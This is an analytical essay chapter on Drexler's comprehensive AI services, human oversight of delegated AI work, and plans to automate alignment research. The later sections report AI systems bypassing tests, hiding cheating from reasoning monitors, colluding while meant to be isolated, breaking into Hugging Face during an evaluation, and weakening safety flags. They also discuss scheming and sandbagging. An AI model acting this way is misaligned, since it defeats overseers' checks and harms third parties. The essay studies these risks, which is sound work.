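The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. When someone requests a task that no existing system can do, development services interpret the request, ask questions, then build, test and monitor a system that can. Drexler called the result *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the EA Global conference, he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the generality that the G stands for in AGI, without implying an agent.

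His model also separates learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems, and a released AI system can likewise do its job without learning from it. This matters for safety because a hospital can test a fixed version of its admission software before using it. If the software keeps rewriting itself, the hospital will soon be running a version it never tested.

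Bostrom had argued that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler accepted this for agents with open-ended goals, but his main safety argument was that a service with a bounded task, such as one with a deadline and a budget, usually gains nothing from such behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared training to engineers optimising a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, neither of which produces a vehicle that is good at everything.

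The bound is effective only if it is tight enough. In discussion with another researcher, Richard Ngo, Shah accepted that a service would seize extra resources if it could use them before its deadline. The hope was that short tasks would not leave enough time for this. That seems reasonable for translating a page, but less so for managing a hospital's budget over five years.

Developers would have other controls, even over components whose workings they couldn't read. Drexler's list includes limiting the information a component receives, limiting its size, restarting it from an earlier version, and having independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He didn't think these measures solved the problem of controlling AGI agents. AI services could help someone build such an agent, and he thought someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. Services could also empower criminals,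 or harm people while pleasing them.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Gwern had argued that competition would push people out of any process they slowed down. Drexler replied that people can be involved in research in ways that cause no delay. A person *participates* when she acts inside the research loop, for example by choosing each experiment, and the loop may have to wait for her. She *guides* the research when she sets its objectives and judges its results. She *monitors* it when she watches where information and computing power go and what the finished components can do, so that she can step in if something looks dangerous.

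Suppose an automated research system completes a cycle of experiments every hour. If a person must spend an hour approving each cycle, the research runs at half speed. If she reviews the work once a week, it runs at full speed, but a problem may go unnoticed for up to 168 cycles.

Drexler thought that basic research could tolerate this. A new training method has no direct effect on anyone until somebody uses it in an application, so a monitor can intervene before then. This works only if the research system can't act outside the laboratory, and one with internet access can do so before the weekly review, much as Bostrom feared a tool might act during its search. The monitor must also understand what she sees, which becomes harder as AI does more of the work.

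Drexler explicitly left applications out of this argument, since they affect people directly and often need many rounds of human feedback. He expected oversight to be worthwhile there, because finding out what people want is part of making a useful product. His example was medical research. Some writers on AI risk had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and then kidnaps people to experiment on them. Drexler answered that no sensible developer would treat cancer research as one task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, and the law already requires people to oversee experiments on patients.

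AI could also direct human attention to the cases that need it. Drexler proposed training models on news, law, fiction and other records to predict what people approve of. If such a model predicted that people would care about some feature of a plan, but couldn't predict with confidence whether they would approve, the system would consult them. As with the previews Katja Grace discussed, the system won't flag a consequence it has failed to predict.

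### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler agreed that competition would lead people to hand some decisions to AI. A side that waits for a person to guide a missile or make a trade within milliseconds may lose, and he expected people to delegate such *tactical* decisions even at some risk. He thought *strategic* decisions were different because the stakes are higher, the criteria are less clear and there is usually more time. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them without giving up much of the benefit.

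Drexler gave the example of American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades, yet which provides for an overwhelming response within a short time. A person can likewise approve a strategy in advance that leaves room for fast reactions. Even in a sudden crisis, he wrote, a leader could choose quickly by instinct from a menu of good options. He concluded that senior decision-makers would probably keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

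The distinction is useful but less stable than it looks. A series of fast tactical exchanges can leave a government with only bad strategic options, so it has in effect delegated the strategic decision too. A leader's wish to stay in charge also doesn't protect her organisation from rivals. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) asked why a company would keep a chief executive who could not improve on the strategy one AI proposed or on how another carried it out. Removing her would combine the two AIs into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

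Shah expected people to remain in charge of nearly all important decisions for some time, because a chief executive who only checks an AI's advice need not slow the company much. Ngo replied that such a person would be more like a board of directors, with the AI as the real chief executive. Ngo is right if the company carries on when the person is called away. Shah's version remains augmentation only if the AI's plan waits for the person's approval and she is able to judge it.

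### Advice that does not aim to persuade

A leader who chooses among options from an AI adviser has real authority only if the adviser presents them honestly. In 2012, Armstrong worried that a tool might select advice because people would accept it. Drexler proposed a training method that would, at least in principle, remove this incentive.

Suppose an adviser's score is 10 if the client adopts its plan and 2 if she does not. With a plain description, 40 per cent of clients adopt the plan. With a slanted one, which exaggerates the benefits and plays down the risks, 90 per cent do. If p is the chance of adoption, an adviser that developers reward for results can expect to score

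10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

| Message | Chance of adoption | Expected score for results | Expected score given adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |

Under the first scoring rule, slanting the message raises the score from 5.2 to 9.2. Drexler instead proposes scoring the result given that the client adopts the plan. That score is 10 with either message, so the adviser gains nothing by slanting the message.

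The two rules can also lead to different recommendations. Suppose a second plan would score only 8 if adopted, but 90 per cent of clients would accept it when the adviser describes it plainly. If an adviser rewarded for results can only describe plans plainly, it expects 7.4 from recommending that plan and 5.2 from recommending the better one, so it recommends the worse plan. Drexler's adviser still recommends the better one, even though most clients will turn it down.

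Slanting the message does harm because the scores usually omit some of what the client cares about. If they captured everything, slanting would leave the average client better off. A hospital might score its software by how quickly patients leave their beds, while a doctor also cares whether a patient can manage at home. She can veto a plan that neglects this, but a persuasive message makes her less likely to do so. Drexler's rule doesn't improve the score, so the adviser may still propose a plan that achieves the stated aim in a harmful way. He acknowledged that avoiding this depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

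He also suggested that advisers present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, without ranking them on a single scale. They would include an option unless another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A doctor might see one plan with a shorter hospital stay and another with a lower risk of readmission, and decide how to weigh the two.

Drexler's argument treats a plan's value if adopted as independent of its chance of being adopted. That holds if the developer already knows the value, or if adoption is unrelated to who would benefit. But a developer may have to learn the value from clients who chose to accept the plan, and an adviser can then raise its score by influencing which clients accept.

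Suppose half the clients would score 14 with the plan and half would score 6, while everyone would score 2 without it. Under a plain message, 40 per cent of each group accept, and the average score among those who accept is 10. The adviser then finds wording that appeals to the first group and puts off the second, so that 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second accept. The average among those who accept becomes

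(0.6 × 14 + 0.2 × 6) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 12.

The plan is the same, and overall adoption is still 40 per cent, but the adviser's score has risen by two points. The adviser achieved this partly by driving away half of the second-group clients who would otherwise have accepted, each of whom would have gained four points. Similarly, hospital software scored only on patients whose doctors followed its advice could learn to discourage doctors from using a helpful treatment on their frailest patients.

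Drexler's section on advice doesn't address this problem, although his model is prone to it. He expected developers to improve services by pooling results and user feedback from many deployed systems. An adviser that stays fixed during use cannot learn to select its clients, but its successor can learn to do so from those records. Developers could avoid the bias by randomly assigning plans to clients who agree to it, as in a medical trial, or by scoring each plan with a separate forecast that the adviser's wording cannot affect. Random assignment is hardly practical for choosing a national strategy, though it can be used to compare two routine treatments.

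Training on users' approval brings the original incentive back more directly. Clients who rate advice when they receive it are rating the message, often before anyone knows the result, and may rate a flattering or overconfident message higher than an accurate one. Drexler wrote that where companies compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. His scoring rule shows that advice need not be manipulative, but it gives companies no reason to adopt the rule if manipulation sells.

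### Whether integrated agents would do better

Ngo thought services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that services would remain the best technology. His central objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

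He used his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide between services. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another write them up. People also use mostly the same mental abilities for very different tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to build one system that had them and could learn new tasks quickly.

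Shah made a related point from the history of machine learning. In image recognition and language processing, researchers had often got better results from *end-to-end training*, in which one network learns a whole task from input to output, than from designing separate parts and connecting them. He expected the first systems with very broad abilities to be collections of services, because structured systems need less computing power. He expected a single agent to outperform these collections at most tasks once developers could build one.

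Drexler replied that a unified agent only looks simpler. It still has to plan, design, test and coordinate, and developers still have to build those functions even if they are inside one opaque system. Any method that could integrate them within an agent should also work for connecting services. In correspondence with Shah, he added that most skills need few direct links to one another. Knowing organic chemistry helps little with ancient Greek, so a system that does both gains little from merging them.

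This answers the claim that services cannot be integrated, but the safety case depends partly on not integrating them too closely. Shah pointed out that if developers train services together until they exchange information in forms people can't read, the boundaries between them stop being useful for inspection. The hospital would then have separately named programs but could no longer tell what its discharge software had learned from its billing software. Drexler's services can have tight integration or clear boundaries at any given connection, but not both, and competition will often favour integration.

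Two years later Shah gave a more qualified forecast. He thought end-to-end training would eventually outperform structured systems on any given task once there was enough data and computing power, and that harder tasks would need more of both. Structured systems would therefore handle the most complex work at any time, until single systems caught up and people moved on to something harder. If he is right, Drexler's services and unified agents could coexist for a long time, and the risk depends on which tasks are dangerous when single systems become able to do them.

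Ngo accepted that services were significantly less likely than agents to cause a catastrophe, but he still wanted most technical research to concentrate on agents. He reasoned that cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth (5 percentage points) is worth slightly more than cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points). These percentages were illustrative, and slightly different ones could reverse the conclusion.

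### Joining services into an agent

Services could become dangerous even if agents never outcompeted them, because someone could assemble them into an agent. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why anyone with access to highly capable services would wait to do so. In his report, Drexler imagined a period in which people used superhuman services to prepare strong defences before uncontrolled agents appeared. Dai argued that if the same services made agents easy to build, services and agents would arrive at almost the same time, leaving no such period.

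Shah used a simple example to show why the parts might remain safe. One service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the plan's next step. Both tasks are bounded, but together the services can pursue a project that lasts for years, because limiting how long the planner thinks does not limit how far ahead it can plan. Dai replied that the plan itself might include deceiving people or gaining power.

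Shah then conceded that he had drawn the wrong conclusion from his example, because the dangerous aims could reappear in the plan even if neither service had them. He still thought this arrangement easier to make safe, because a written plan passes between the two services and a person or another system can read it. Dai worried that someone in a hurry would remove the parts that made the plan readable and have the planner write directly for the machine that executes it.

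In their exchange, the safety of a service-based system depends on how its services are connected. If a hospital's planning software writes "discharge all patients over 80 by Friday", a doctor can stop the plan if the next program waits for approval before carrying it out. Drexler's boundaries between services provide places to add an approval or a check, but they do not ensure that anyone adds one.

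Ngo identified the overseer, the service that would combine many others to do an unfamiliar task, as the component most likely to cause trouble. It would need to understand the world broadly, plan well and follow a project for as long as it lasts. Such a service would be hard to keep bounded, and if it acquired goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. The question is then, again, whether the divided version would perform well enough for people to choose it.

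### Drexler's revisions after language models

In 2023 Drexler compared most of the report's sections with what had happened since. He thought its general model had held up well, although he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and developers had instead built single language models that could provide many of them. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a broad model to a task with further training or instructions.

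He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that AGI agents would be more complex to build, because they showed that one system could have a wide range of abilities. General agents now seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he considered their development likely even though services reduced their value. Like Gwern, he was troubled by how readily a language model could play a role, including that of a person seeking power.

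Other evidence supported Drexler. Language models had gained their broad abilities from text, so developers did not need to produce such abilities by training agents to pursue goals in open-ended environments. Ngo had cited that kind of training as a reason to expect AGI to resemble an agent. In 2023 Drexler therefore had a better case for separating knowledge from agency, though he had less reason to expect them to stay separate.

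In his later essays, Drexler put more weight on how people organise AI than on what each component is. He argued in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that evolution made self-preservation basic to animals because only survivors reproduced. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for performing tasks and pleasing users, which he compared to breeding domestic animals. He wrote that by default this produces systems that apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task.

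The title overstates Drexler's position, as he later acknowledged. He allows in the essay that self-preserving behaviour can come from imitating people, reinforcement learning or commercial pressure. He called these causes "contingent", meaning that they are not built into intelligence itself and designers could change them. That is a good reason to try to change them, but it is little reassurance where developers have commercial reasons to train agents for long, independent work.

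He also changed which danger he put first. In 2019 he mentioned competition for users as a complication at the end of his argument about advice. By 2025 his primary concern was AI that pleases people, with catastrophic consequences, and he warned that people could lose judgment and ability. This threatens augmentation in particular, because a person whose adviser has learned to please her may keep all her formal powers but use them badly.

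Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, draws together two years of his writing and describes what he calls agency architectures. Competing AI systems propose and criticise plans, and people choose among them with help from AI advisers. Other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and budgets, and still others assess the results so that people can revise the plan. He modelled this on how large organisations already work, and claimed that the whole could be trustworthy even if some components were unreliable.

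### How far today's multi-agent systems fit

Drexler claims in the same essay that AI has developed in this direction. He points to the spread of systems that combine several models with other software, and to "agentic" products that organise work around tasks. Many multi-agent systems do resemble what he described, at least in design. A lead model divides a job into parts, gives each part to another model with its own instructions and tools, and assembles the results. These other models may run for only a few minutes, and people can inspect the record of their messages.

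The workers are often copies of one general model, however, and differ only in their instructions and permissions. A translation service of the kind Drexler described in 2019 could not book a hospital bed unless someone had trained it to. A language model assigned to translate may already be able to book one, so the hospital must rely on denying it access to the booking system. Drexler accepts this change in his 2025 essay, which describes systems whose scope is "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". Such limits can work, but they make the software that grants permissions much more important than it was in his 2019 account.

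Copies of a system are also poor at checking one another's work. In his report, Drexler considers diversity among systems essential for independent checks. If discharge software makes ten serious errors and an unrelated reviewing system misses one in ten, about one error gets through. A copy with the same blind spots may miss nearly all ten. Developers can make models differ through training or instructions, but just labeling a copy a reviewer is unlikely to be enough.

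The lead model resembles the overseer that worried Ngo, since it needs broad knowledge and has to follow a project from beginning to end. Drexler introduced a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, with the remark that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". That describes the division of labour accurately, but a lead model that can start other agents, instruct them and judge their work has most of the practical powers of a general agent. A budget, a deadline and a required human decision would bring it closer to a service. If its operator lets it relax all of these limits by itself, calling it a service does little to describe the risk.

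The role people play when they use coding agents fits Drexler's account better. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is close to guiding the work without participating much in it. Users differ in whether they also monitor the work, and the software can't guarantee that they will.

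Drexler's framework fits worst where agents interact outside any organisation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, described parts of the internet filling with AI systems that run social media accounts or other agents and talk to one another. Drexler's controls assume that someone assigns the roles, limits what each system receives and can revise the plan. When agents belonging to thousands of owners exchange messages in public, each owner can limit only her own agent, and there is no shared plan to revise.

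## The case for delegation as a safety strategy, 2022–2026

Drexler expected people to make the largest decisions and leave most of the work to AI services. From 2022, OpenAI planned to go further and delegate safety research itself, because AI might improve faster than people could study its dangers. That concern about speed is one of three arguments that delegation can make AI safer as well as cheaper. The other two are that people are sometimes the least safe part of a system, and that some work is so easy to check that it hardly matters who did it.

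### Automating alignment research

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) three months before it released ChatGPT. In it, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed the more modest goal of aligning a system just capable enough to make faster and better progress on alignment than people could. The system would gradually take over the research, and people would spend more of their time reviewing its work.

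OpenAI was already training models on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can rate the answers accurately, so OpenAI also trained models to help the raters. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50 per cent more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that had been written to be plausible but wrong. The last part of OpenAI's plan was to train models to do alignment research.

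The plan depended on the belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it". It also predicted that a system with human-level ability in only the relevant fields would be easier to align than one much smarter than people. It acknowledged that these views could be wrong, that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use, and that an AI reviewer might amplify its own biases.

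In a March 2022 post quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike also worried that by the time a system could contribute much to alignment, it might already be speeding up AI development even more. He reasoned that most of the time in experimental alignment research goes on the same tasks as in other machine-learning research.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case for the strategy in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He described two feedback loops, one in which capable AI helps people build more capable AI and another in which it helps them make AI safe. The danger is that the first loop speeds up while the second still depends on human labor. If a laboratory has 50 safety researchers and needs 100 researcher-years of work before it can safely build a system, that work will take two years. If automation lets the laboratory build the system in six months, the researchers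 will have done only a quarter of the safety work by then.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argued that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If people can build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they can also build an alignment MVP and then have its help. They might also manage to build an alignment MVP even if they can't build an aligned superintelligence. He didn't show that people can build either, or that expert-level research would be enough, and he accepted that both might be false.

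Carlsmith also distinguished an alignment MVP from a "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research. Before a hand-off, AI could run the research at full speed while people read the results and stepped in when they found a problem. These people would be like the doctor who has fifteen minutes to cancel an order. In 2023, supporters of cyborgism had proposed a rival plan in which people would steer language models directly and remain the researchers.

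### How much research agents now do

By September 2026, OpenAI believed it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that an automated researcher could also do safety or alignment research. It added that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". People still set the priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

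OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a rise from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

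The agents may have improved less than these figures suggest, because researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". In OpenAI's September analysis, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

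Whether delegation saves a researcher time depends on how long she takes to check the result. Suppose she could do a task in T hours, an agent succeeds with probability q, and checking takes c hours. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, delegating costs her an average of

c + (1 − q)T

hours, which saves time only if c is less than qT. For a three-hour task, she could afford to spend about 41 minutes checking at the March success rate, and 83 minutes at the October rate. An hour's check would have wasted her time in March but saved time in October.

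Other evidence suggests that automation is advancing quickly. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this, but it had no controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. METR's own tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant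 to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

None of these figures measures how much of the automated work makes AI safer. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models that write code for alignment experiments, run the experiments and plot the results, and others that monitor models' reasoning or audit them for bad behaviour. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area that the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff who had moved into safety work and the aftermath of a serious incident in July. Having more people on the problem is good for safety, but the increase is little evidence that AI can do the work.

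### When the person is the less safe part

A human check helps only if the person catches more errors than she adds. Gwern questioned whether airline pilots do, and accident records alone could not settle the question. Driverless taxis provide better evidence because they cover large distances with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo, the largest American operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

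Waymo has an interest in this result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, also found a large advantage. Its study counted crashes that a typical driver would report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

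Comparing the crash rates of autonomous vehicles and human drivers takes some work because companies must report incidents that ordinary drivers would never mention. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported autonomous vehicle crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. They could study Waymo only because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash. The evidence supports delegating city driving to Waymo's system, but it doesn't show that other companies' systems are safe.

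It also compares delegation with ordinary human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A supporter of augmentation would prefer a comparison with alert drivers whose cars warn them of hazards and brake in emergencies. Waymo might well be safer than those drivers too, but probably by less than 82 per cent.

Good average performance can also hide poor behaviour in unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. After the earlier pause, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles and previous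 problems with flooded roads, school buses and a San Francisco blackout that had turned off traffic signals.

Most human drivers would understand that a police car blocking the road means they should stop, and any who didn't would make that mistake individually. Thousands of Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. But one repair to that software can also improve every car, whereas teaching one bad driver to slow down doesn't improve the others.

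California's response shows how people can oversee a delegated task without approving each action. The state withdrew Waymo's permission to drive on freeways, and the company's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This oversight was possible because the early mistakes were visible and survivable, and because people could still drive on the freeways themselves. A hospital considering autonomous AI would need a comparable record for its own patients, and doctors who could resume the work.

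### Results that are cheap to check

Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars were reliable, but some work needs no such record because it can be checked directly. If a stranger hands you a completed Sudoku, you can check every row, column and box in a minute or two, even if you could never have solved it and have good reason to distrust the stranger.

*Formal verification* applies this idea to software. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets it, in a language precise enough for a computer to read. A proof checker, which can be a fairly small program, tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People have to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the proof or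 trust its author.

A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years. A proof can cover them all at once, just as a proof about triangles applies to every triangle.

Formal verification used to take too much labor for most software. Engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. Language models could reduce this labor because they can now write machine-checkable proofs. Delegating this work requires unusually little trust, since software can reject a bad proof even if an untrustworthy model wrote it.

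A person must still judge whether the specification covers what matters. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program's answers are correct.

If a programmer specifies only that a sorting function's output must be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification. She also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Similarly, a hospital might obtain a proof that its software never discharges a patient whose record lists chest pain. If a nurse has typed "tightness when breathing", the software can send the patient home and the proof would still hold.

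AI can help write specifications, but someone must still decide whether they express what people want, because a proof checker can't. Verification makes the human task much smaller, since a person can study a page of requirements instead of thousands of lines of code.

A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it can catch mistakes, such as a sign error, that are easy to miss in a long mathematical argument written for people. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

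Most checks are less reliable than this, and an unreliable check works worst when the delegate rarely succeeds. If the delegate succeeds with probability q, and a fraction f of its failures get past the reviewer, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f).

The table applies this to three of OpenAI's success rates and to a rate of 1%. In these examples, the reviewer accepts all the good work, and the rates at which failed attempts pass review are illustrative.

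| Delegate's success rate | Wrong results accepted if 10% of failures get through | If 1% get through | If none get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks) | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 25% (code for running models) | 23.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1% (long shots) | 90.8% | 49.7% | 0% |

If a delegate gets the right answer only once in a hundred tries, a perfect check can still pick out that answer. But if the check accepts one in every hundred wrong answers, about half the answers it accepts will be wrong. Delegating difficult work on a large scale therefore requires much better checks than delegating routine work does.

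### Delegates that cheat

The table assumes that failures get past the reviewer by accident. A delegate that cheats produces failures that are more likely to pass review, because it is trying to satisfy the check instead of doing the task.

Carlsmith noted in 2025 that models were already cheating on the kinds of programming task that AI research depends on, for example by bypassing the tests meant to check their code. Carlsmith also cited an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which training a model against the bad intentions displayed in its written reasoning hid the cheating but did not remove it.

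Even if agents cheated in only 1 per cent of tasks, a laboratory that gave them 1,000 tasks a day would have to find about 10 cases a day, some of them disguised as good work.

The most serious known failure of delegation came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

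A cybersecurity test encourages agents to look for weaknesses, so the incident probably overstates how often agents would do this in ordinary research. It still counts against plans in which many agents check one another, because those plans depend on the checkers working separately. Drexler had worried that copies of a model would share blind spots, and these agents went further by cooperating.

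AI agents given delegated work can also damage oversight. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour. An agent with permission to edit safety software can disable a check by mistake as easily as on purpose, so a laboratory that delegates safety research has reason to deny its agents that permission.

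OpenAI did show that it could take back some of the work. After the July incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In August it restricted its Astra model again, after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the restriction did not slow the company's overall research much.

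### Trusting AI to align AI

The oldest objection to automated alignment research is that it is circular. People have no good reason to trust an AI's research on alignment unless they can tell whether the AI is aligned, and if they can tell, they have already solved much of the problem they wanted its help with.

A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* gave the example of a funding organisation that expects AGI in 2050. The organisation wants an AI that would say so if this forecast rested on groundless thinking and social conformity, but it can train the AI only on its own writing. The commenter asked how the AI would learn to tell the organisation that its forecast was wrong. Similarly, researchers who can't distinguish good alignment arguments from bad ones may train an AI to produce whichever arguments they find convincing.

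OpenAI replied in 2022 that checking work is easier than doing it. This is true of Sudoku and formal proofs, but Carlsmith argued that it holds much better for some kinds of alignment research than for others.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurement | The number goes up or down | Making a model cheat less often |
| Experiments and mathematics | New predictions, further experiments, proofs | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
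| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe |

People have a good record of judging experiments and mathematics, but a much weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and forecasting, where experts often disagree for generations. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first, while people can still check it, and using that work to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

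One of his suggested experiments uses string theory, a highly specialised branch of physics. Researchers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to work with the model and see whether they reached the same results. If they did, the method would have helped people judge work beyond their own expertise. In another approach, researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still grade, to estimate how it will do on problems they can't.

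These experiments could fail if the AI is *scheming*, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming model could work honestly on every problem that people can grade but sabotage its work on the others. It could also withhold its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and hoped the same would be true of the first models able to automate alignment research. If those models were scheming, he would trust them only with work that people could check thoroughly, and only until researchers found a way to prevent scheming.

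*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that even if scheming were ruled out, research agents could still produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. A laboratory might then release a misaligned system by accident. Suppose a safety assessment depends on 20 findings, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, even though a reviewer who examined any one of them would probably find nothing wrong.

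This objection is stronger than the original charge of circularity, because Carlsmith's staged approach answers that charge only where people can extend their trust from work they can check to work they can't. He agreed that conceptual research was the part people were least likely to be able to evaluate. He also thought people might need few new conceptual advances to build an alignment MVP, but expected them to need more to build superintelligence safely.

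A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* observed that developers can ultimately judge ordinary AI development by revenue, or by the output of chips and electricity, and can try again after a failure. Evaluating alignment research depends on human judgment, and a mistake may be permanent. If this difference holds, automation may speed up AI development more than alignment research, as Leike had feared in 2022. Carlsmith accepted that even if automation succeeded, there would still be a need to slow the development of more capable AI, because people would need time to do the alignment research and to decide whether they believed it.

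## Cyborgism, 2023: people steering language models directly

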